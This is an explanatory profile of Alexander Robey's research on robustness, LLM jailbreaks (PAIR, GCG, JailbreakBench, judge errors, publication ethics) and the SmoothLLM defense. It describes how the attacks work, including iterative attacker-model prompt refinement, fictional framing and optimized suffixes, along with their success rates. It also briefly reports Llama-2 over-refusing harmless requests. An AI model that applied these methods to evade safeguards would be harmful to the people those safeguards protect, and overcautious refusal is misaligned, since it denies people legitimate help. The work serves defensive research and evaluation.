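# Alexander Robey on jailbreaking language models and robots, and on defending them

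## Robey's career and his work on robustness before chatbots

Alexander Robey is a machine learning researcher who looks for ways to attack AI systems and defend them. He is best known for attacks on chatbots and, with RoboPAIR, on robots controlled by language models. Before that, he studied an older problem, the robustness of image classifiers. A model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter.

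A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and answers prompts. It can also write plans or code for a robot to execute. Alignment is training meant to make a model follow human intentions, including by refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, and the attack success rate is the fraction of attempted jailbreaks that succeed. An adversarial example, an older and related concept, is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a defense holds under stated assumptions.

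Robey studied mathematics and engineering at Swarthmore College, then did his PhD at the University of Pennsylvania from 2018 to 2024 under Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. In September 2024 he became a postdoc with J. Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University and a research consultant to Gray Swan AI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Robey's CV lists both posts as running to May 2026, but GRASP Lab's press release of April 29, 2026, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, already calls him a former Carnegie Mellon postdoc. Neither document mentions a later job. Gray Swan's research list, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, includes two 2025 papers that Robey co-wrote, one on attacks against the models that steer robots and the other on building safety into a model from the start of its training.

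His thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), has three parts. The first two cover small changes to images and shifts in the kind of data a model receives, and they include most of his work from before October 2023. The third covers jailbreaking and includes SmoothLLM, his defense for chatbots.

### Adversarial training as a game

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and answers with the highest. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, can alter that answer. The most effective remedy in practice has been adversarial training, which means training a model on worst-case altered inputs so that it resists them. As a formula:

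$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta)_i \neq y\}\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, an attacker looks for a change $\eta$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the model $f_\theta$ pick the wrong label. The bracket equals 1 if such a change exists and 0 if it does not. The defender then chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average of this value as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game because any gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender.

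Gradient-based training can't use this formula directly because it follows the slope of a function, and an error count has no useful slope. A small change to the parameters almost always leaves the count the same. Practitioners therefore replace the count with a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The attacker then tries to increase the surrogate loss, and the trainer tries to reduce it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that increase the loss and brings the total change back within the budget whenever it exceeds it.

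### The case for a non-zero-sum game

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), published at the ICLR conference in 2024, Robey, Pappas and colleagues argue that this replacement is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so when the defender lowers the surrogate, the error has to come down with it. This is why ordinary training with cross-entropy works, and it remains true when there is an attacker.

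The attacker tries to maximize the surrogate, but the surrogate is only an upper bound on the error, so a change that makes it as large as possible can still leave the model's answer correct. The paper gives an example, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose there are ten labels and the attacker can choose between two changes. Change A spreads the model's probability almost evenly, with 11% on the right label, 9% on one wrong label and 10% on each of the other eight. Change B splits it between two labels, with 49% on the right one and 51% on a wrong one. Only B causes an error. But the cross-entropy is about 2.2 for A and about 0.7 for B, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks A and concludes that the model withstood the attack.

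The mistake then affects training. A defender who trains on changes like A, which were not chosen to cause errors, has no guarantee of doing better against an opponent who is trying to cause them.

So the attacker needs a different target. For each wrong label $j$, define the margin violation as the score of the wrong label minus the score of the right one:

$$M_\theta(x,y)_j = f_\theta(x)_j - f_\theta(x)_y$$

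A positive value means that the wrong label wins. Gradient methods can work with this quantity, and its sign is exactly the thing the attacker cares about. Robey and colleagues prove that if an attacker finds the largest margin violation over all wrong labels and all permitted changes, a positive value yields an adversarial example, and a value of zero or less means that none exists for that image. Putting the two players together gives a problem with two levels:

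$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta^\star),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta^\star\in\arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ M_\theta(x+\eta,y)_j$$

The defender minimizes the surrogate loss $\ell$ at the upper level, and the attacker maximizes the margin violation at the lower level. These are different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The logic looks right, but it shows only that an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can miss, not how often. The theorem also requires the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network may not find. Experiments are needed to measure how much using the wrong target matters.

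### What BETA achieved on CIFAR-10

The two-level formula leads to an algorithm called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. For each wrong label, BETA starts from a random change within the budget and takes a fixed number of gradient steps to raise that label's margin violation, bringing the change back within the budget after each step. After trying every wrong label, it keeps the change that produced the largest violation. Training a model on the changes BETA finds, with cross-entropy as the defender's loss, is called BETA-AT.

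Robey and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks widely used to rank robust models, as the benchmark. AutoAttack ran for 100 iterations with five restarts, while BETA ran for 30 iterations with one start. On nine of the leading robust models, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. The strongest model's accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack.

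BETA and AutoAttack are effectively tied, though AutoAttack is slightly ahead every time. APGD-T, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also aims at particular wrong labels. Given the same 30 iterations as BETA, it matched BETA on one model and slightly beat it on the other eight. BETA was therefore no stronger than a good existing targeted attack, but it was simpler and came with an explanation of why targeted attacks had been giving more accurate estimates than plain PGD.

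In the same experiments, one model trained with PGD kept 46.74% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack and 43.64% against a ten-step BETA attack. The usual test, which gives the attacker the wrong target, therefore overstated the model's robustness by about three points.

The training results look more striking at first. Models trained against PGD suffer from robust overfitting, meaning that their accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Here it fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last, compared with a drop from 45.67% to 45.39% for BETA-AT. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong surrogate, but they tested only one network design on one dataset, which is thin support for so general a claim. A developer who saves the best checkpoint also gets about the same robustness from the older methods.

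Robey concedes in the thesis that BETA-AT requires more computation than ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training computes one altered image per example, whereas BETA-AT computes one for each wrong label and keeps only the best. This is tolerable with ten labels, but a thousand labels would require 999 attacks on every training image.

### Guarantees, averages and natural changes

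All of these robustness figures come from attacking a model and measuring how often it still answers correctly, so a better attack can always lower them. Some of Robey's earliest papers sought mathematical guarantees, called certificates, instead. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that computes an upper bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the output can move at most $L$ times as far as the input, and the correct label's score exceeds the runner-up's by $m$, then no change to the input smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the answer. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) ranks LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative that a polynomial-time method provides, but reports that the method has severe trouble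 scaling to the deep, wide networks used in practice.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, sought a similar guarantee for robots. A control barrier function is used to keep a robot inside a safe set of states. Its value is positive inside the set and negative just outside, and in every safe state at least one available action keeps the value from dropping below zero. They learned such functions from examples of safe behavior, including people steering two simulated drones past each other in a video game, and proved that the robot stays safe if its dynamics are known and the examples are dense enough. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, applied the idea to camera images in a driving simulator.

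Adversarial training tends to make models less accurate on ordinary images, and two other projects dealt with this side effect. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021), Robey, Chamon and colleagues showed that adversarial training is equivalent to training on a particular probability distribution of changes. Their method looks for the most robust model among those whose ordinary loss stays under a set limit. In the thesis's CIFAR-10 tests, it kept 50.02% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 47.07% for PGD training, and was slightly more accurate on clean images.

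The second project, probabilistic robustness, relaxes the goal so that a model only has to be right on all but a small fraction of the possible changes. A model trained this way loses little accuracy on clean images. It scored 93.82% on CIFAR-10, against 94.38% for ordinary training and 84.38% for PGD training. But a PGD attack cut the same model's accuracy to 0.71%, so robustness to nearly all random changes gives almost no protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

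Many real changes to images have natural causes, such as snow on a traffic sign, which changes the color of many pixels by far more than the usual adversarial budget allows. For model-based robust training, Robey trained a generative model to imitate such changes, then trained the classifier on the hardest versions it could produce. He reported gains of up to 15 points on traffic signs in weather worse than any in the training data. His work on domain generalization extended this to models that learn from several sources of data and must then handle a source they have never seen, for instance in medical imaging. A related 2022 paper by Allan Zhou, Robey and others, *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, examines whether a network that has learned to ignore some change in one class of image also ignores it in other classes.

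### Tested accuracy and certified robustness

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, with Robey as a joint first author, combined the learned changes with certificates. They attached a generative model to the front of a classifier and used a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check whether the classifier correctly labels every image the generator can produce within a set range. The guarantee depends on how accurately the generator models the real change, and the classifiers had to be much smaller than those in common use. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) records that the team behind the verifier later submitted a problem of this kind to an annual contest. The problem used the same change as one of the 2022 paper's experiments, which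 sheared handwritten digits from the MNIST collection so that they slant.

In that experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the same classifier in four ways. They measured each version's accuracy on sheared test digits. Then they took the first 500 images that each version classified correctly and counted how many the verifier could certify at a smaller and a larger shift.

| Training method | Accuracy on sheared digits | Certified, smaller shift | Certified, larger shift |
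|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based training | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Model-based training did best throughout because it was the only method designed with advance knowledge of the shearing. IRM, which looks for features that stay predictive across different sources of data, and PGD had test scores less than a point apart, and their certified shares were almost equal at the smaller shift. Surprisingly, when the shift doubled, the verifier could still certify 73.8% of the checked images for PGD but only 37.0% for IRM. IRM's share was also far below that of ordinary training, which had the worst test score of the four. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed the gap in guaranteed robustness between PGD and IRM. Some uncertified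 images may still withstand shearing, because the verifier can also run out of time.

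## How jailbreaks are found, judged and compared

Jailbreaks are harder to measure than an image classifier's errors, which anyone with a list of correct labels can count. A jailbreak attacker can write any text, whereas attacks on image classifiers are limited in how much they can change the pixels. Someone also has to decide whether the model's answer counts as harmful. Robey's work on chatbots, which began in October 2023, addresses both difficulties.

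### Readable sentences and optimized strings

Some automated jailbreaks are sentences a person could have written. Others use a string of apparent gibberish that a program has tuned, piece by piece, until the model complies. The best-known program of this type is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou, J. Zico Kolter and colleagues published in 2023. It resembles the gradient attacks on images, but it swaps fragments of text instead of adjusting pixels.

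Optimized strings take a lot of computation to find. GCG needs access to a model's internals, so it can't run directly on a closed commercial system. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG, run on open models, used about 256,000 queries (prompts sent to the model) for each harmful request. That took nearly two hours on a high-end graphics processor. The paper's own attack, PAIR, writes readable prompts and needs no access to the internals. When it succeeded, it typically needed a few dozen queries or fewer.

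Readable attacks are also harder to filter out. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. On Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's also worked on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, however, GCG's worked slightly more often, at 57% against 52% for PAIR's.

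### PAIR then and now

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacking language model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the answer is not a jailbreak, the exchange goes back to the attacking model, which proposes a new prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for three rounds each, so PAIR used at most 90 queries on one request.

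The paper dates from October 2023, but its best-known results come from a July 2024 revision. PAIR succeeded on about 50% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 88% to Vicuna-13B and 73% to Google's Gemini-Pro. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than 3 cents. The "twenty queries" in the title is approximate, since the average success took 10 queries on Vicuna and between 23 and 33 on the GPT models and Gemini. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests to Meta's Llama-2, and on 3% and 0% of requests to two Claude models.

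Refinement also contributed less to PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) than its name suggests. PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and further rounds brought diminishing returns. Much of its success seems to come from trying many different opening prompts.

Those target models are now obsolete, and their successors vary widely in how well they resist PAIR. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran PAIR on commercial models in late 2025 and scored their resistance from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 mini 75, Gemini 3 Flash 20 and GPT-4o 5. Gemini 3 Flash was the newest of the four, so a recent model is not necessarily resistant.

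Stronger models have done better, though none is immune. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that PAIR succeeded in 7.66% of 4,346 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8. The figure for Claude Fable 5 was 4.70%, which Franco treats as a lower bound because that run covered only 27 of 55 subcategories of harm. Franco did not complete a PAIR run on the later Fable 5.1, but a related attack that explores a branching tree of prompts succeeded on 8.75% of requests to that model, compared with 5.02% for Fable 5. Part of that gap may be because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

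Human testers report a similar trend. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules and now needs several hours. It still bypassed every system it tested.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a success rate

Each of these percentages depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak. To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues collected 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labeled every pair, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. Six automated judges then labeled the same pairs.

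| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Phrase-matching rules from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

Robey and his coauthors chose Llama Guard to judge PAIR's jailbreaks because it is an open model that other researchers could rerun, and because they cared most about avoiding false alarms. They describe its false alarm rate as the lowest of the six judges. The BERT classifier's rate was lower, but it missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard missed almost half, so PAIR's published success rates may well be too low.

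An invented example shows how false alarms push the other way. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and 20 truly succeed, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time in each direction. It flags 18 of the 20 real jailbreaks, plus 8 of the 80 failures, so the measured success rate is 26%. In general, if $s$ is the true rate, $\alpha$ the share of harmless responses that the judge flags and $\beta$ the share of jailbreaks that it misses, then:

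$$\text{measured rate} = s(1-\beta) + (1-s)\alpha$$

With the same judge and a true rate of only 2%, the measured rate is 11.6%, almost six times as high. False alarms matter more as models get safer, because the judge has more failed attempts to misclassify.

Something similar happened with Opus 4.8, where a single fast scorer guided the attack and flagged apparent successes. Franco then had five models from different companies judge each flagged response again, and counted only those that at least four rated harmful. The panel confirmed 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes. If Franco had relied on the first scorer alone, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%. The panel is also an imperfect standard. Over the whole study, one model rated 20% of the flagged responses harmful, while the other four rated between 58% and 67% harmful.

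A judge's error rates change with the attack, the target model and the type of request, so researchers cannot measure them once and then solve the equation for $s$. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on responses that five attacks, including PAIR, drew from open-weight models. The judges did little better than chance. The test was unusually hard because it included only responses that another judge had already flagged, and by the paper's counts people found just 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. Still, the errors were large enough to change the ranking in one comparison, where an attack that draws a very large number of responses had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

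Judges can also miss many jailbreaks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three general chat models as judges on 596 responses that people had labeled. The models caught between 6% and 65% of the jailbreaks. Gao recommends that every paper check its judge against a human-labeled sample and publish the error rates. Readers probably need at least that much information to interpret a success rate.

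### JailbreakBench

By early 2024, papers on jailbreaking differed in their harmful requests, their judges and how they counted the resources an attack used, and many withheld their prompts. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark meant to fix this. Robey was one of the paper's four joint first authors.

The benchmark has a fixed list of 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation, so every success rate refers to the same requests. Each behavior has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps identify models and defenses that achieve safety by refusing too much. PAIR could hardly break Llama-2, but some of that apparent robustness was overcaution. Even with no added defense, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

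A fixed judge makes the scores comparable. Chao and colleagues tested six candidates on 300 examples and picked Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. GPT-4 did about as well, but its owner can change it without notice. People who submit attacks or defenses are not allowed to use the official judge in their methods, since they could end up exploiting its mistakes.

The benchmark also publishes its artifacts (the prompts, the models' responses, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries) so that other researchers can rerun an attack instead of trusting a reported percentage. A public leaderboard collects the results and records how much access to the model each attack needed, so that readers don't unknowingly compare an attack from outside with one that needs the model's internals.

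JailbreakBench's results illustrate why attacks have to be compared using the same judge. PAIR beat GCG on Vicuna by 88% to 56% in the PAIR paper, but lost to it by 69% to 80% in JailbreakBench. Both papers used the same 100 behaviors and nearly the same attack settings, but the PAIR paper used Llama Guard as its judge and JailbreakBench used Llama-3-70B. The change of judge is the most likely reason the ranking reversed.

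JailbreakBench covers only text, and attackers may not alter the developer's standing instructions or write the beginning of the model's reply. Its first tests of defenses reused prompts found on undefended models. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, could do better, so those results are only a lower limit on the danger. Scores for closed models also go out of date. GCG's success rate on the GPT models, which had been 47% for GPT-3.5, dropped to about 5% after the artifacts came out, probably because OpenAI had patched the models.

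Researchers adopted the benchmark quickly, and within two months the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5 were using it. It is less clear whether it is still a common standard, since the 2026 evaluations described above use other collections. Deniz and colleagues ran PAIR on an older set called AdvBench, Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* used HarmBench, and Franco used a list of 7,826 requests. PAIR seems to have stayed in use more than the benchmark, since three of those four evaluations include it.

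### Why publish attacks at all

A Princeton account of Robey's robot research, which he quotes on his website, describes his method as anticipating malicious attacks to work out how to defend against them. The reason for doing this is the same as it was for image classifiers, where testing with a weak attack made a model seem more robust than it was. Against Llama-2, for example, PAIR succeeded on none of the JailbreakBench behaviors and GCG on 3%, but a third attack, based on random search, succeeded on 90%. A developer who had tried only the first two would have thought the model nearly immune.

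This is a convincing reason to look for strong attacks. It doesn't show that finding one leads to a defense, and PAIR still worked on some major commercial models two years after its release. It also doesn't show that researchers should publish what they find, since they could report it privately to the companies.

Chao and colleagues give three reasons for publishing the JailbreakBench prompts. The code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could produce such prompts themselves. Most of the information the prompts extract was available through search engines, and developers can train models on known jailbreaks to make them more resistant. The team also shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before releasing them.

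One objection is that publication also helps attackers. PAIR is automatic, cheap to run and usable without special hardware, which helps criminals as much as safety testers. The first reason also can't justify publishing a new method, because a new method isn't yet public. The second was reasonable for 100 text requests to the models of 2024, but it weakens as models become able to do more than repeat what is on the web. Franco found that PAIR's success rate against Opus 4.8 was highest on cybersecurity requests, at 18.5%, and a search engine doesn't write working exploits to order.

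The third reason is stronger, at least for fixed prompts. Companies can block a known prompt, as the fall in GCG's success on the GPT models suggests, and Franco found that fixed disguises for harmful requests now work less than 0.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But patches don't reach copies of open models that people have already downloaded, and blocking old prompts doesn't stop a program like PAIR from writing new ones. Publishing such a method is therefore riskier than publishing a list of prompts. It has also had a substantial benefit, because outsiders such as Deniz and Franco have been able to test companies' models without relying on the companies' own reports. None of the three reasons is based on a measurement of how often criminals use published attacks, so weighing the risks of publication against its benefits remains a matter of judgment. For the prompts released in 2024,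 the benefits seem to outweigh the risks.

### The Safe Harbor proposal

Another obstacle to independent testing is that the companies' terms of service often forbid it. In March 2024, Robey and 22 other researchers proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The researchers argue that the risk of losing an account or being sued discourages people from studying the most serious flaws.

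They ask companies for two voluntary commitments. In the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, including under US laws against unauthorized computer access and against bypassing copyright protections. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The promise would cover only civil suits, because a company can't waive criminal law.

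Under the other commitment, companies would try not to suspend researchers' accounts for testing that follows the rules, and would offer a transparent appeal if they did. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that companies couldn't favor the ones they like.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or collecting their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. That delay partly reduces the worry about publication, since it gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. It helps less when the flaw is a general weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

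Longpre and colleagues argue that claiming to be a researcher would not be enough to shield a malicious user, because protection would depend on what the person did. A court or reviewer would examine that afterwards, and anyone who had broken the rules would lose protection. This works well for the legal promise. Protecting accounts is harder, because a company has to decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening, and a real attack can look just like a test. Approval in advance would help, but it would exclude independent researchers without an institution.

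Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although the authors found the scope ambiguous. Later progress appears to have been limited. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was still calling for protection from lawsuits and account suspensions, and pointed out that companies could promise much of this by contract without waiting for legislation.

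## SmoothLLM and the limits of its guarantee

In October 2023, the month he released PAIR, Robey also published a defense based on a weakness in the strings of gibberish that GCG adds to harmful requests. GCG tunes an exact sequence of characters, so a few errors usually ruin it. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) changed a few characters of these strings at random and tried them again. The original strings had worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama-2, but with a tenth of their characters replaced, they worked less than 1% of the time.

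### Voting over altered copies

The operator of a chatbot can't tell where in a prompt an attack string sits, or whether there is one at all. SmoothLLM therefore scatters random changes over the whole prompt. A single set of changes might miss the string, so it uses several copies and a vote:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, pick $q$% of the characters at random and replace them with random characters.
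3. Send every copy to the model and collect the answers.
4. Have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak, and take a majority vote. A tie counts as safe.
5. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority, chosen at random.

If the changes break the attack in most copies, most answers are safe and the user receives one of those. Someone who asks a harmless question gets an answer to a slightly misspelled version of it. Robey and colleagues also tried inserting characters and overwriting one continuous block of characters.

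Step 4 puts a judge inside the defense, so the judge's mistakes affect the protection as well as the measurement. In the GCG tests, the judge was a list of phrases typical of refusals, and any answer without one counted as a jailbreak. When $q$ was large, the models often replied that the question was a meaningless series of words, which this judge counted as a jailbreak. With only a few copies, increasing $q$ could therefore raise the measured attack success rate.

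### Results by attack and model

SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama-2. It did the same on five commercial models that Robey and colleagues attacked with strings made for the open models, although the rate on two of the five, both Claude models, was already below 2% without any defense. The success rate of the random-search attack that had been so effective against Llama-2 fell to nearly zero, as did that of AmpleGCG, which trains a model to write GCG-style strings. These figures come from the best combination of $N$ and $q$ for each model, so they somewhat overstate how well the defense works.

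A comparison on the JailbreakBench requests used fixed settings for SmoothLLM: ten copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed in each copy. It also included the perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
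| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

The simpler filter did just as well as SmoothLLM against GCG. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, cutting the average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter cut it to 36%. But with SmoothLLM in place, PAIR still worked on almost half of the requests to Vicuna and a quarter of those to GPT-4.

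PAIR's prompts are harder to break because they work through their meaning. A typical one wraps the request in a fictional story, which is still clear with a few wrong letters. This is a problem for any defense that adds typos, because language models can understand misspelled text. That ability lets SmoothLLM still answer ordinary questions, but it also keeps PAIR's prompts working.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute the gradients it needs through random character changes and a vote, so they built a smooth approximation of SmoothLLM, optimized attack strings against it, and used those strings on the real defense. The new strings were no stronger than ordinary ones. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since it rules out one adaptive method, aimed at an approximation, and we can infer little from it about attacks that don't need gradients.

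### Extra queries and worse answers

With $N$ copies, the operator has to generate $N$ answers to every prompt. But two copies, with 10% of characters replaced, were enough to cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2. On the blog DebugML, the team called SmoothLLM "a cheap defense for an expensive attack." Ten copies took about four seconds per prompt, a tiny fraction of the time GCG needs to produce one string.

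That comparison leaves out how often each side has to do the computation. An attacker can make a string once and reuse it, whereas the operator has to run SmoothLLM on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless. The comparison also depends on GCG being unusually slow. PAIR's average successful attack on Vicuna used no more queries than SmoothLLM uses on a single prompt at the settings in the table.

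The altered prompts also lead to worse answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Vicuna scored 77.4% without a defense. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, it scored 71.9% when the changes formed one block and 66.1% when they were scattered. Scattered changes reduced accuracy more, but they were better at stopping GCG.

SmoothLLM reduced performance most on tasks with exact instructions. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with Robey as a joint first author, measured how often a model's answers met requirements such as using only lower-case letters. Under SmoothLLM with scattered replacements, Vicuna's score dropped from 46.8% to 18.7% and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 38.3%.

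Robey and colleagues describe a variant that scored as well as the undefended model on a test of this kind. It answers the original prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. As described, this shouldn't work as a defense, because an attack string that fails in the altered copies produces a safe vote, and the original prompt, with the string intact, would then jailbreak the model. Yet the variant's measured attack success rates were close to those of ordinary SmoothLLM, so the tests presumably used a different rule.

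### What the certificate guarantees

SmoothLLM's certificate gives the probability that the vote stops an attack. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy of an attack prompt gets a safe answer. The copies are independent, so the number of safe answers behaves like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. The defense succeeds if at least half are safe, so its chance of success adds up the chances of every such number $j$:

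$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \sum_{j \ge N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.8$ and there are five copies. The chances of exactly three, four and five safe answers are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, so the defense succeeds 94% of the time. With eleven copies it succeeds 99% of the time. But if $\alpha = 0.4$, five copies succeed only 32% of the time and eleven only 25%, although a single altered copy would be safe 40% of the time. With an odd number of copies, voting lowers the success rate whenever $\alpha$ is below one half. An even number helps the defender slightly, because ties count as safe.

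All of this is ordinary probability, and it applies to PAIR as much as to GCG. The difficulty is in knowing $\alpha$. To calculate it, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "$k$-unstable," which means that the attack fails if $k$ or more of the string's characters change and works if fewer do. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that the random changes hit the string at least $k$ times. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the string and $r$ get replaced. If $h$ is the number of hits, then approximately:

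$$\alpha \approx \sum_{h \ge k} \binom{s}{h}\binom{m-s}{r-h} \Big/ \binom{m}{r}$$

(The approximation ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The June 2024 revision of the paper also has the equivalent of $\binom{r}{h}$ where $\binom{s}{h}$ belongs, which miscounts the ways of hitting the string.)

The result is very sensitive to $k$. The average attack prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the string. Changing 5% of the prompt means replacing eight characters, of which four or five would typically be in the string. With ten copies, the defense almost always succeeds if $k$ is 2 ($\alpha \approx 0.99$), succeeds roughly two-thirds of the time if $k$ is 5 ($\alpha \approx 0.5$), and practically never succeeds if $k$ is 8 ($\alpha \approx 0.01$). The operator can compensate by changing more characters, but that makes ordinary answers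 worse, and nobody knows in advance what $k$ will be for a new string.

This is a weaker kind of guarantee than the ones Robey had worked on for image classifiers. Those rely on a bound on how fast a network's output can change, and the defender can examine the network in advance. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on $k$, a property of the attack string, which the attacker chooses.

### A more realistic premise

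Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the premise on small versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests. They found no threshold at which attacks abruptly stop working. The success rate fell quickly over the first few changed characters and then leveled off above zero. A curve of this form fitted the results well, where $i$ is the number of changed characters:

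$$\text{success rate}(i) \approx a e^{-bi} + c$$

For GCG on Llama-2 with scattered replacements, the fitted values were $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$. Six changes bring the success rate down to about 4%, and no number of changes brings it below 1.3%. The original premise is therefore too pessimistic below $k$, where many attacks already fail, and too optimistic above $k$, where some still work. For PAIR, the success rate fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value.

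Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the premise with a looser one. A string is "$(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable" if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee then needs only one adjustment:

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ characters of the string are hit}]$$

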